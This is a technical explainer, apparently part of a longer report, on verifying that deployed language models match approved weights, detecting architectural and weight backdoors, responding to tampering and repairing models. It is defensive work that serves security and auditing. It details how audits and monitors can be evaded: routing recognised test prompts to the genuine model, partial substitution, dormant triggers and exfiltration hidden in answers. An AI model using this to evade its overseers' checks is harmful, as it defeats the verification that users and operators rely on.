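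| Checksum of each block | About one addition per weight per check | Up to the interval between checks | Changes that cancel out, and changes reversed between checks |

Lin and colleagues mention checksums as a defence but don't measure their overhead, so the last row is only an estimate of the work involved. A model reads all or most of its weights for every token, so software could in principle add them up as they are read and check each layer just before using it.

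Hashes and checksums rely on the machine to check itself, so an intruder with full control can replace the checking program or make it always report "passed". A customer of an outside provider has the same problem, because the provider controls both the machine and the report.

### How attestation works

Attestation moves the checking into hardware that the machine's operator can't easily alter. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have this feature, as do server processors from Intel and AMD. The details vary, but a typical check works like this:

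1. The manufacturer puts a private key inside each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That software hashes the next piece, and so on up to the program that will serve the model. The chip stores these hashes, called *measurements*, in registers that software can add to but not overwrite.
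3. The serving program hashes the model's files as it loads them and adds the result to the measurements.
4. The user sends the server a new random number.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and the public key of the server's encrypted connection.
6. The user checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with the values they expect. If everything matches, the user sends requests over that connection and no other.

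The random number stops a provider from reusing a report it made before changing the model. The connection key stops the provider from showing a report from one machine while answering requests on another.

In this example, with invented four-digit hashes, the provider runs the right software but has loaded the wrong model:

| What was measured | Expected hash | Hash in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
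| Start-up software | 7b20 | 7b20 | Match |
| Operating system | c914 | c914 | Match |
| Serving program | 05ae | 05ae | Match |
| Model files | e3d7 | 41f8 | Different |

The last row exists only because of step 3. A chip does not distinguish a model from other data, so if the serving program doesn't hash the weights, the report will be genuine and every line will match its expected value, whichever weights the provider loads. Anyone reviewing an attestation should first check which files it covers.

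The user also needs a trustworthy source for the expected hashes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires open-source serving software, which outsiders can build and hash themselves, and some way to distribute or verify the model's hash. A signed manifest can supply the model's hash. If the model is secret, an auditor who has examined it can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

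Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 GPU. With 64 requests at a time, the trusted environment reduced output by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. Busy services mostly resemble the first case, so the slowdown is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Customers can't add attestation from outside, so they depend on providers choosing to offer it.

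### What attestation leaves out

A measurement describes what the machine loaded, but the model can change afterwards. An intruder might use a security flaw in the serving program to alter the weights in memory, and the next report would still contain the old hash. The isolation makes some changes harder. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's version gives one customer the whole GPU, which prevents the sharing that their attack needs.

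The measurement may not cover everything that affects an answer, such as a system prompt that the provider adds to each request or an adapter that the program fetches after start-up. The encrypted connection also has to end inside the measured environment. If it ends at an ordinary server in front of that environment, the server can read the requests and send some of them to a different model.

Finally, the user has to trust the chip. Cai and colleagues describe attestation as replacing trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware manufacturer. Someone who extracted a chip's private key could forge its reports. As with a signature on a file, a match is no evidence that the approved model was free of backdoors.

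### Comparing answers with those of a known copy

Without attestation, a customer who can only query a model has to judge it by its answers, and can't expect them to match those of a reference copy exactly. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers and to their own copies of two open models, always taking the most likely next token. The outputs never matched exactly, because providers use different hardware and software, and the resulting small rounding differences can change a word.

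A tester can instead collect many answers and compare them statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) set out the approach that later work builds on. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the service is running the same model as the trusted copy, two answers from different sources should match at about as many positions as two answers from one source.

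Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree in 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree in 20, but one of each agree in only 17. The test statistic is

20 + 20 − 2×17 = 6

To decide whether a statistic of 6 is large, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate it, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ. A service running the unaltered model will fail about one test in 20.

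Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the changes they tried, such as quantisation and watermarking. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Chance would account for only one or two of these. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be anything from deliberate quantisation to a badly implemented setting.

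### Providers who try to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that replaces the model for only some requests by mixing answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service. On smaller models, it detected even complete replacement less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit versions, so its power seems to depend heavily on the model and the software running it.

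Other checks did no better. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of original and quantised models were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. For example, one 70-billion-weight model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking a model its name is even less reliable, because the provider can use the system prompt to tell it what to answer.

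A provider can also recognise the audit. If the tester uses a public benchmark, the provider can send those questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore proposes a test that needs few queries and uses prompts indistinguishable from ordinary traffic. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the tester takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among about 100 from a local copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank.

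Passing Gao and colleagues' test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, used the test as a second check on a fingerprinting method. The test flagged one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on two benchmarks. The study warns that a pass doesn't prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the questions asked.

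### Tracking probabilities over time

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before choosing one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which reveal more than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities. The test repeats this 10 times, averages the results for each token and compares them with the averages from an earlier date. If one token's average has moved from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.80 to −1.70, the average difference is 0.11. Random splits again show whether that is more than normal variation.

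The tests covered 290 altered versions of five open models, many with very small changes. The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) for telling changed models from unchanged ones, and the cost of testing a service every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the tester sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 25 prompts, with answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |
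| Algebra benchmark | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", with answers of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The last two AUCs differ by less than the margin of error, but the methods differ greatly in cost. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although small adapters were harder for every method to detect.

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year if it ran every hour, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They asked four providers, but none confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so the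 true error rate in live use is unknown.

Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a later method that doesn't need them. B3IT looks for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to the minimum, an unchanged model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then always outputs the same one.

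If two output tokens are exactly tied, three samples from an unchanged model will all be the same with probability 2×(1/2)³, or 25%, so one prompt is a poor test. The chance that this happens on all five of five independent prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000. B3IT uses five prompts with three samples each, and compares them with 50 reference samples per prompt. Its AUC was 0.9, against 0.61 for the best other method that uses only output tokens at the same cost. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, it found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection of requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

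### Why a dormant backdoor passes

None of these tests is likely to contain a trigger, so they will miss a well-gated architectural backdoor, however many samples the tester takes.

Tracking might detect a backdoor that someone fine-tuned into the weights, even if the backdoor stays dormant, because fine-tuning on one subject usually shifts a model's probabilities slightly on all the others. Neither of the two tracking studies tested this on backdoors. A customer who noticed the shift also couldn't tell whether it came from a backdoor, a routine update or a new GPU.

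Tracking a model over time also only works if the first measurement was of the unaltered model. If the provider had already made the change, later measurements will match the first and won't reveal it.

### Rechecking real requests

An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a model eventually sends the trigger, and the service has to answer it. An operator who records requests and answers can therefore rerun some of the requests on an approved copy of the model and compare the answers, without having to guess the trigger.

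*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a gateway logs every input and output, along with the model version and the *seed*, the starting number for the model's random choices. An isolated server with a trusted copy of the model then recomputes a random selection of the outputs to check them. The system is meant to catch an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers, but it detects other departures from the approved model in the same way.

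If the operator rechecks a fraction f of all requests, each triggered request escapes with probability 1 − f. The probability of rechecking at least one of k triggered requests is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 1% and k at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Share rechecked | 1 triggered request | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
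| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.99% | Almost 100% |

For a 95% chance of catching the attacker, k has to be about 3/f, which is 300 triggered requests at a 1% recheck rate. Rechecking will therefore probably catch an attacker who uses a trigger 300 times, regardless of the total number of requests. An attacker who needs to use it only once has a 99% chance of escaping.

These figures assume that every triggered answer differs detectably from the approved model's. If the comparison detects only half of them, f must be halved, and the 63% falls to 39%. The checker must also choose the requests secretly, after the service has answered them. Otherwise an intruder could answer the selected requests with the genuine model.

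Rechecking an answer costs less than generating it. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but the checking server can process every token of the request and the finished answer at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the saving at a factor of three to five, so rechecking 1% of requests should add well under 1% to the computing bill.

### Telling rounding errors from tampering

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so even an unmodified copy would normally give a different answer. In one common method, the software adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. Reusing the recorded seed reproduces the same random numbers, which solves most of this problem.

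Suppose the scores for "sat" and "lay" are 2.0 and 1.6, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the model writes "lay". A checking server with different hardware might calculate 2.11 and 2.49, which still gives "lay". If the totals had been 2.500 and 2.501, rounding could have reversed their order, and a server running the unaltered model could have written either word. But if the recorded answer contains "Moscow", with a total of −2.5, the gap of 5 is far too large to be a rounding difference.

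Karvonen and colleagues use this gap as their measure. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three candidates. To learn how large the gap can be without tampering, the checker runs the approved model on every type of hardware that the operator accepts. The method distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Accepting more types of hardware makes the method less sensitive. When the untampered examples for one 30-billion-weight model came from two types of GPU, a small change in the randomness setting became hard to detect.

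Rinberg and colleagues likewise found that rounding left about 2% of tokens undetermined. They estimated how likely each recorded token was under honest rounding, and set a threshold using normal traffic. That estimate alone wasn't reliable enough, because about 0.1% of honest tokens from the 30-billion-weight model got the worst possible score. They therefore added a second test, which labels an unlikely token "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers were applied (the top eight in the main result), and "dangerous" otherwise.

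For the 30-billion-weight model, this left an intruder less than 0.5% of the normal capacity for hiding data, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). If the rate applies to each token, a service that rechecks 10 million tokens a day would have either 100,000 or 1,000 false alarms a day. An operator would need to measure the rate before relying on the system.

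The results concern hidden data, and a backdoor can leave much less evidence. One backdoor makes a vision-language model answer "No" when asked whether a harmful image is harmful. The approved copy would answer "Yes", but "No" is probably its second choice, so the token would count only as suspicious, as do up to 0.5% of honest tokens. A false refusal is easier to catch, but mainly in its first few words. Given the opening "I'm sorry, but I", the checking model will also predict a refusal, so the rest of the answer will match. Averaging over a long answer could hide the evidence, so a team looking for backdoors should also examine the largest gap in each answer and group suspicious tokens by user. Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of grouping to the operator.

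The system also works only if the intruder does not control the log, the random selection or the checking server. If both servers run a program built with the same malicious compiler, their outputs will match even on requests that trigger the malicious behaviour. A customer who has the weights of an open model can do some of this checking without the provider's help, by sending requests with the randomness turned off and comparing the responses with those from a trusted copy.

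### Checking without running the model again

Many customers don't have a GPU large enough to rerun the model and reproduce an answer. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that an ordinary computer can do. While answering, the provider calculates a *commitment* to the model's activations, a short tag that fixes their values much as a Merkle root fixes the contents of a file. The customer then selects layers, and the provider must supply the requested values with a proof that they match the tag. If the provider changes any value after committing, the proof fails.

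On LLaMA2, the method added 0.97% to the provider's computing time, and the customer's check took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. Baser and colleagues report that the method was up to 48% more robust against attacks designed to evade it than the best earlier method, which requires the customer to have a GPU.

The proofs are cryptographically strong, but they establish only that the provider has been consistent with what it committed to. Baser and colleagues state that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance", so the values could have come from another model. Detecting a wrong answer also depends on which layers the customer examines. If a change affects one layer of 32 and the customer picks four at random, the chance of examining the changed layer is 12.5%. Baser and colleagues improve on this by choosing the layers that matter most to the output, but the guarantee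 is still statistical.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove that uncertainty. The provider commits to the approved weights once, then proves that it calculated each answer from those weights, without revealing them. The customer doesn't need a copy of the model or special hardware from a trusted manufacturer. A provider that added a gate to the model couldn't produce a valid proof for a triggered answer, but the proof wouldn't detect a backdoor already in the committed model.

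Proofs still take too long for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove a single token from a 7-billion-weight model. Another, zkLLM, takes 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-weight model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. They also quote an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proofs. This seems too pessimistic, since the weights don't change between tokens and one pass can process a whole finished answer. Baser and colleagues put the time in 2026 at minutes per query, still far too slow for a chatbot.

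Proving only a random sample of answers would reduce the computing required. If one 803-second proof could cover an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 would add an average of 0.8 seconds of computing per answer. The provider would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the customer had chosen. As with rechecking, the chance of detection would reach 63% only after an attacker had used the trigger about 1,000 times.

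## Responding to a failed check and judging whether the checks are good enough

A wrong hash or an unexplained operation shows that a model differs from the approved one, but not why. An interrupted download and a backdoor can set off the same warning, so the team has to protect its users and keep the evidence before it knows which one it has. A sensible order is:

1. Stop any more machines from loading the model.
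2. Preserve the files, the logs and, if possible, the contents of memory.
3. Find the last version that still verifies.
4. Locate the difference.
5. Look for an innocent cause.
6. Rebuild the model from a trusted source.
7. Review what the altered model did while it was in use.

### From the warning to the cause

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight language model, converts it to ONNX, quantises it to eight bits and runs it on 12 servers. It keeps a signed manifest for each stage. On Monday, a new server does not load the model because the hash of model.onnx does not match the manifest. The 12 running servers had restarted from the same file on Friday night, using a script that skipped the check.

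The company blocks the file and moves its users to an older approved version. Engineers disconnect the 12 servers but leave them switched on until they have copied the memory, because a restart would erase any change that exists only there. They copy the suspect files to storage that nobody can overwrite, along with records of who wrote to the folder, which builds ran and what users asked. Downloading the model again into the same folder would destroy the best evidence. The engineers should open the suspect files only on an isolated machine, in case the files contain malware.

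The download and the converted model still match their manifests. Wednesday's backup of the quantised model also matches, but Friday's doesn't, so the change happened between Wednesday and Friday. According to the logs, an engineer updated the converter on Thursday and exported the model again without asking for approval.

An innocent explanation for a failed check, such as a converter update, has to account for the whole difference. For example, a graph comparison might list 12 operations that the approved version lacks. If engineers repeat the export on a clean machine with the new converter and eight of the 12 reappear, the update explains only those eight. Somebody added the other four, which form a path that compares the input with a constant and changes the output if the two match.

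If all 12 had reappeared, this would have shown only that the converter adds them. The engineers would still have had to check that the converter was genuine and match each operation to a known rewrite.

| Possible innocent cause | What the difference looks like | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted download | A shorter file, or damage in one stretch of it | A new download, saved elsewhere, has the recorded hash |
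| Re-export | New names, a new order or merged operations | The same converter and settings produce the same file, and known rewrites explain every operation |
| Library update | Replaced operations or small numerical differences | The old library reproduces the approved file and the new one reproduces the suspect file |
| Wrong version deployed | Differences almost everywhere | The hashes match the manifest of another approved version |

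### Rebuilding the model and reviewing its answers

Before rebuilding, the company has to find out how the intruder got in, or the intruder can alter the new version too. It should also replace any signing key the intruder could have used. It then repeats the work from the last stage that passed its check, which here is the converted model from before Thursday. Childress and colleagues warn that a compromised build tool can reinsert a backdoor after a successful repair, so the company should rebuild with a separately obtained copy of each tool and then compare the graph again.

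Downloading the model again by name isn't always safe. A case study in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes how security researchers at Unit 42 found models whose original Hugging Face account no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a malicious model under the old model's name. Deployments through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry then fetched the replacement. A company could have detected the swap by checking the downloaded files against a recorded hash of the originals.

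The review of past answers should start from the last time the company can show that the servers held the approved model, here Friday's restart. At 200,000 requests a day, three days produce 600,000 answers. After a confirmed change, the company should recheck all of them, rather than the random 1% that is reasonable for routine monitoring, because a single triggered answer may have done the damage. If rechecking an answer takes a fifth to a third as much computing as generating it, the whole review needs about as much computing as 0.6 to 1 day of normal service.

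Answers that differ from the approved model's show whom the backdoor affected, and may help reconstruct the rule that activates it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. To install one, the attacker needs a training procedure that learns to separate triggers from other inputs. A defender who has the full model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the attacker's model reacts to 98% of triggers, the defender's copy should recognise about 98% of them. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker, because a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the model to learn.

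Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

Getting enough examples is difficult in practice. An attacker may have used 250 poisoned documents but sent the trigger only three times. Three logged requests are too few to repeat the attacker's procedure, and they may be unrepresentative. The result also doesn't cover directly edited weights or added operations, although in the company's case the engineers can read the rule from the four operations. Reconstructing the rule, even perfectly, doesn't remove the backdoor from the model.

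### Comparing the remedies

If the company has a clean approved copy, it should restore it. Repair is mainly for people who have no such copy, or who did expensive further training on a model before discovering the problem.

A backdoor added as a separate path is the easiest change to repair. In the notation used earlier, the backdoor replaces h with h + s·T(x). Deleting s·T(x) leaves h for every input, so triggered inputs get the normal answer and clean inputs get the same answer as before. Deletion is harder when the trigger detector is part of an operation that the model needs, as in the first architectural backdoor, which was inside a pooling step. The engineer then has to replace that step with an ordinary pooling step.

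Childress and colleagues recommend testing the trigger after every cut. If it still works in, say, 40% of cases, another branch remains. They report that Bober-Irizar and colleagues used this method to reduce a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 2% without losing accuracy on clean inputs. That is plausible for a separate branch, but their survey misreported the study of human reviewers, so the figure should be checked against the original. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't run this test and has to rely on finding every suspicious path in the graph.

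Fine-tuning on clean data does little to an added path, because the gate stays closed on every training example, so training has nothing to correct. Even retraining every weight may not help, as the earlier experiment showed. Backdoors in the weights are less durable, but how much of one remains depends on the attack and the new data.

Some methods go further than ordinary fine-tuning. In *unlearning*, the team trains the model on triggered inputs with the correct answers. This requires the team to know every trigger, which may not be possible. Childress and colleagues cite work by Draguns and colleagues on backdoors whose trigger and effect are encrypted inside the model. Even latent adversarial training, a leading method for bringing out hidden behaviour, couldn't reliably activate these backdoors. *Neural attention distillation* trains the suspect model to produce intermediate values like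 those of a trusted model with a similar architecture. A team that has such a model may be better off using it instead.

| Remedy | Backdoor in the weights | Added path | Tampered export tool or compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on clean data | May fade | Survives | Can add the backdoor again |
| Retrain every weight on clean data | Removed | Survives | Can add the backdoor again |
| Cut out the path | No effect | Removed, if the team finds every branch | Can add the backdoor again |
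| Unlearn a known trigger | May remove that trigger | Unreliable | Can add the backdoor again |
| Distil from a trusted model | May weaken it | Unreliable if spread over many layers | Can add the backdoor again |
| Block suspicious inputs | Stays in the model | Stays in the model | Stays in the tool |
| Restore the approved files | Removed | Removed | Can add the backdoor at the next build |
| Rebuild from approved files with trusted tools | Removed | Removed | Avoided |

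Only a rebuild is safe if the team can't explain every difference, doesn't know how the change got in, or suspects a build tool. The last two rows assume that the approved model was clean. A team that tries fine-tuning anyway should save the suspect files first, because fine-tuning can alter every weight and make the unauthorised change impossible to locate.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

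If the company that trained the model may have planted the backdoor, there is no clean version to go back to, and the backdoor may be undetectable by any efficient test. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove such a backdoor anyway. The method builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

One of their examples is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits, and a user wants 20 + 30 but worries that the program gets this sum wrong. The user picks a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The answers should be 67 and 83, because −17 becomes 83 when the count wraps around at 100. The user then asks for 67 + 83 and gets 50, without ever asking the program for 20 + 30. All three answers are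 right with probability 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, that answer is right about 99% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true relationship is y = 3x + 2, and a backdoor makes the model output 0 instead of 32 when x is 10. The user queries the model at x = 4 and x = 6 and gets 14 and 20. Extending the straight line through these two points to x = 10 gives the correct value, 32, without querying the model there. When the model has many inputs, the user chooses two points on a line through the input of interest, repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

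Each of the two points has to look, on its own, like a random input from the whole range. An attacker who corrupted enough of those inputs to matter would lower the model's general accuracy, and the user would notice. Testing inputs close to the original would be much weaker, because an attacker can corrupt every input in a small neighbourhood without visibly affecting accuracy. This is why *randomised smoothing*, a defence that averages a model's answers around an input, doesn't stop deliberate backdoors.

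The method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. The assumptions concern the task instead:

- The correct answers must be close to a known kind of function.
- The inputs must follow a known distribution, such as an even spread over a range.
- The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check with a sample of correct answers.

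The method from Goldwasser and colleagues handles three kinds of function. For linear and polynomial functions, it corrects one answer at a time. For *Fourier-heavy* functions, which include shallow decision trees and yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few inputs, it produces a whole clean model. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then calculates their importance from the user's own data. Any sufficiently accurate model gives a list containing the same important combinations, so the attacker can't influence the result.

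The basic linear method needs the suspect model to be very accurate because errors grow when the user extends the line. With 100 inputs and a tolerated error of 1, the model has to be accurate to within 1/(20×100), or 0.0005, on most inputs. A refined version reduces this growth, but only if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

None of this applies to a language model or an ordinary image classifier, because nobody knows a simple function that predicts the next word of a text or identifies an object in a photograph. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. For now the method could suit a small scoring model from an untrusted supplier, if the user has good reason to think the underlying relationship is simple.

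### Five changes in one supply chain

The company with the 12 servers can use its own supply chain to look for gaps in its checks. The table lists five points where an unauthorised change could be made and assumes, for each one, that everything else can be trusted.

| Where the change happens | Check that catches it | Checks that miss it | Why they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download: a stranger takes over an abandoned account name and uploads altered weights | The signature, checked against the expected publisher | The company's own manifests and later comparisons | They treat the altered download as the original |
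| Conversion: the converter adds a gated path | Comparison of the graphs before and after | The publisher's signature; the final manifest | The signature covers the earlier files, and the company writes the manifest afterwards |
| Quantisation: someone moves one weight by three steps | The rounding limit for each weight | Graph comparison; the final manifest | The operations are unchanged, and the manifest already includes the altered weight |
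| Storage: someone puts an adapter in the approved folder | The final manifest, if the verifier rejects extra files | Graph comparison; a verifier that ignores unlisted files | The comparison took place earlier, and the listed files are intact |
| Memory: an intruder overwrites weights after loading | Repeated hashing of memory from outside the intruder's control | Every check on disk; attestation at loading | The files are intact, and the measurement describes what the machine loaded |

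A benchmark could miss all five changes if they don't affect the model's answers to its questions. A company that relied only on its final signed manifest would catch just one, the added adapter. The manifest is still necessary, but it protects the model only during the short time between signing and loading.

The table also shows that the checks overlap little. If someone skips the graph comparison once, no other check in the table catches the gated path. A second team that repeats the conversion and quantisation with separately obtained tools would catch both the path and the altered weight, so it is worth paying for one when the model is important. None of the checks in the table covers a backdoor that the genuine publisher trained into the model.

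### Measuring the checks with planted changes

To test whether its checks work as described in a table of this kind, an organisation can plant harmless changes and count how many its staff find. MITRE recommends such exercises in an entry on red teams that it added to ATLAS in July 2026. For architecture, the red team attempts controlled unauthorised changes and tests whether review, integrity checking, signing, approval and restoration all work.

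Someone outside the checking team should plant the test changes in copies that no customer uses, then send those copies through the normal route along with unaltered models and approved conversions. The unaltered models are needed to measure false alarms. The checkers shouldn't know when a trial is running. A sealed list of the planted changes lets the organisation remove them afterwards and prevents staff from dismissing a real intrusion as a drill.

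The test changes have to be harmless but still have some effect. Multiplying by one is a poor choice because a good graph comparison is designed to ignore operations that do nothing. A small gated path with a harmless effect is a fairer test.

If the team finds all 30 of 30 planted changes, the process could still miss up to about 10% of such changes, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which gives 3/30. The rule is less accurate when few changes are planted, so the table uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of planted changes.

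| Planted changes, all found | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15%. The first row applies to each kind of change if the 30 changes included six of each of five kinds. If the checks caught all 30, the team can claim a miss rate below about 10% for that mixture, but only below 39% for any one kind.

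Repeating the same kind of trial doesn't show whether the checks would detect other kinds of change. If the verifier skips a folder, it will miss every change there, even if it has found all 300 changes planted elsewhere. An attacker who knows the checks will choose that folder. The organisation should begin by planting at least one change in every file type and at every stage, and only then repeat the trials that depend on human judgement. Hash comparison hardly needs repeating because it gives the same result each time, but a reviewer may read the same graph differently on another occasion.

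Timing the response is also useful, because a team that finds every change is still poorly defended if it takes two weeks to stop the servers.

### What MITRE and the EU AI Act ask for

ATLAS is voluntary guidance, and its advice on manipulated models includes both integrity checks and behavioural testing. The table shows which ATLAS measures MITRE lists for changed weights and for changed architecture.

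| Measure in ATLAS | Changed weights | Changed architecture | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control access to stored models | Listed | Listed | Prevention |
| Sign models and verify the signatures | Listed | Listed | Integrity check |
| Validate the model | Listed | Listed | Behavioural testing |
| Run red-team exercises | Listed | Listed | Test of the defences |
| Clean the training data | Listed | Not listed | Prevention |
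| Keep a history of each dataset | Listed | Not listed | Record keeping |
| Verify checksums of all AI artefacts | Not listed | Not listed | Integrity check |

The last row is surprising, since a checksum is the simplest way to find either kind of change. MITRE lists checksums under supply-chain compromise and unsafe files, but not under manipulated models. The omission matters little in practice to an organisation that verifies signatures, because this includes comparing hashes. But someone who looks up only the entry for manipulated models could miss the easiest check.

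Under the validation measure, users should ensure that acquired models don't respond to backdoor triggers. Tests can't ensure this for an unknown trigger, so validation is no substitute for signing. MITRE also overstates the protection from signing when it calls it a "guarantee" against later manipulation, because signing doesn't protect against stolen keys or changes in memory.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Once the article applies, these systems will have to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or graph comparison, so providers can choose their own methods.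 A good benchmark score would be weak evidence that a provider can detect tampering. Verified manifests and the results of planted-change trials would be much more direct evidence.
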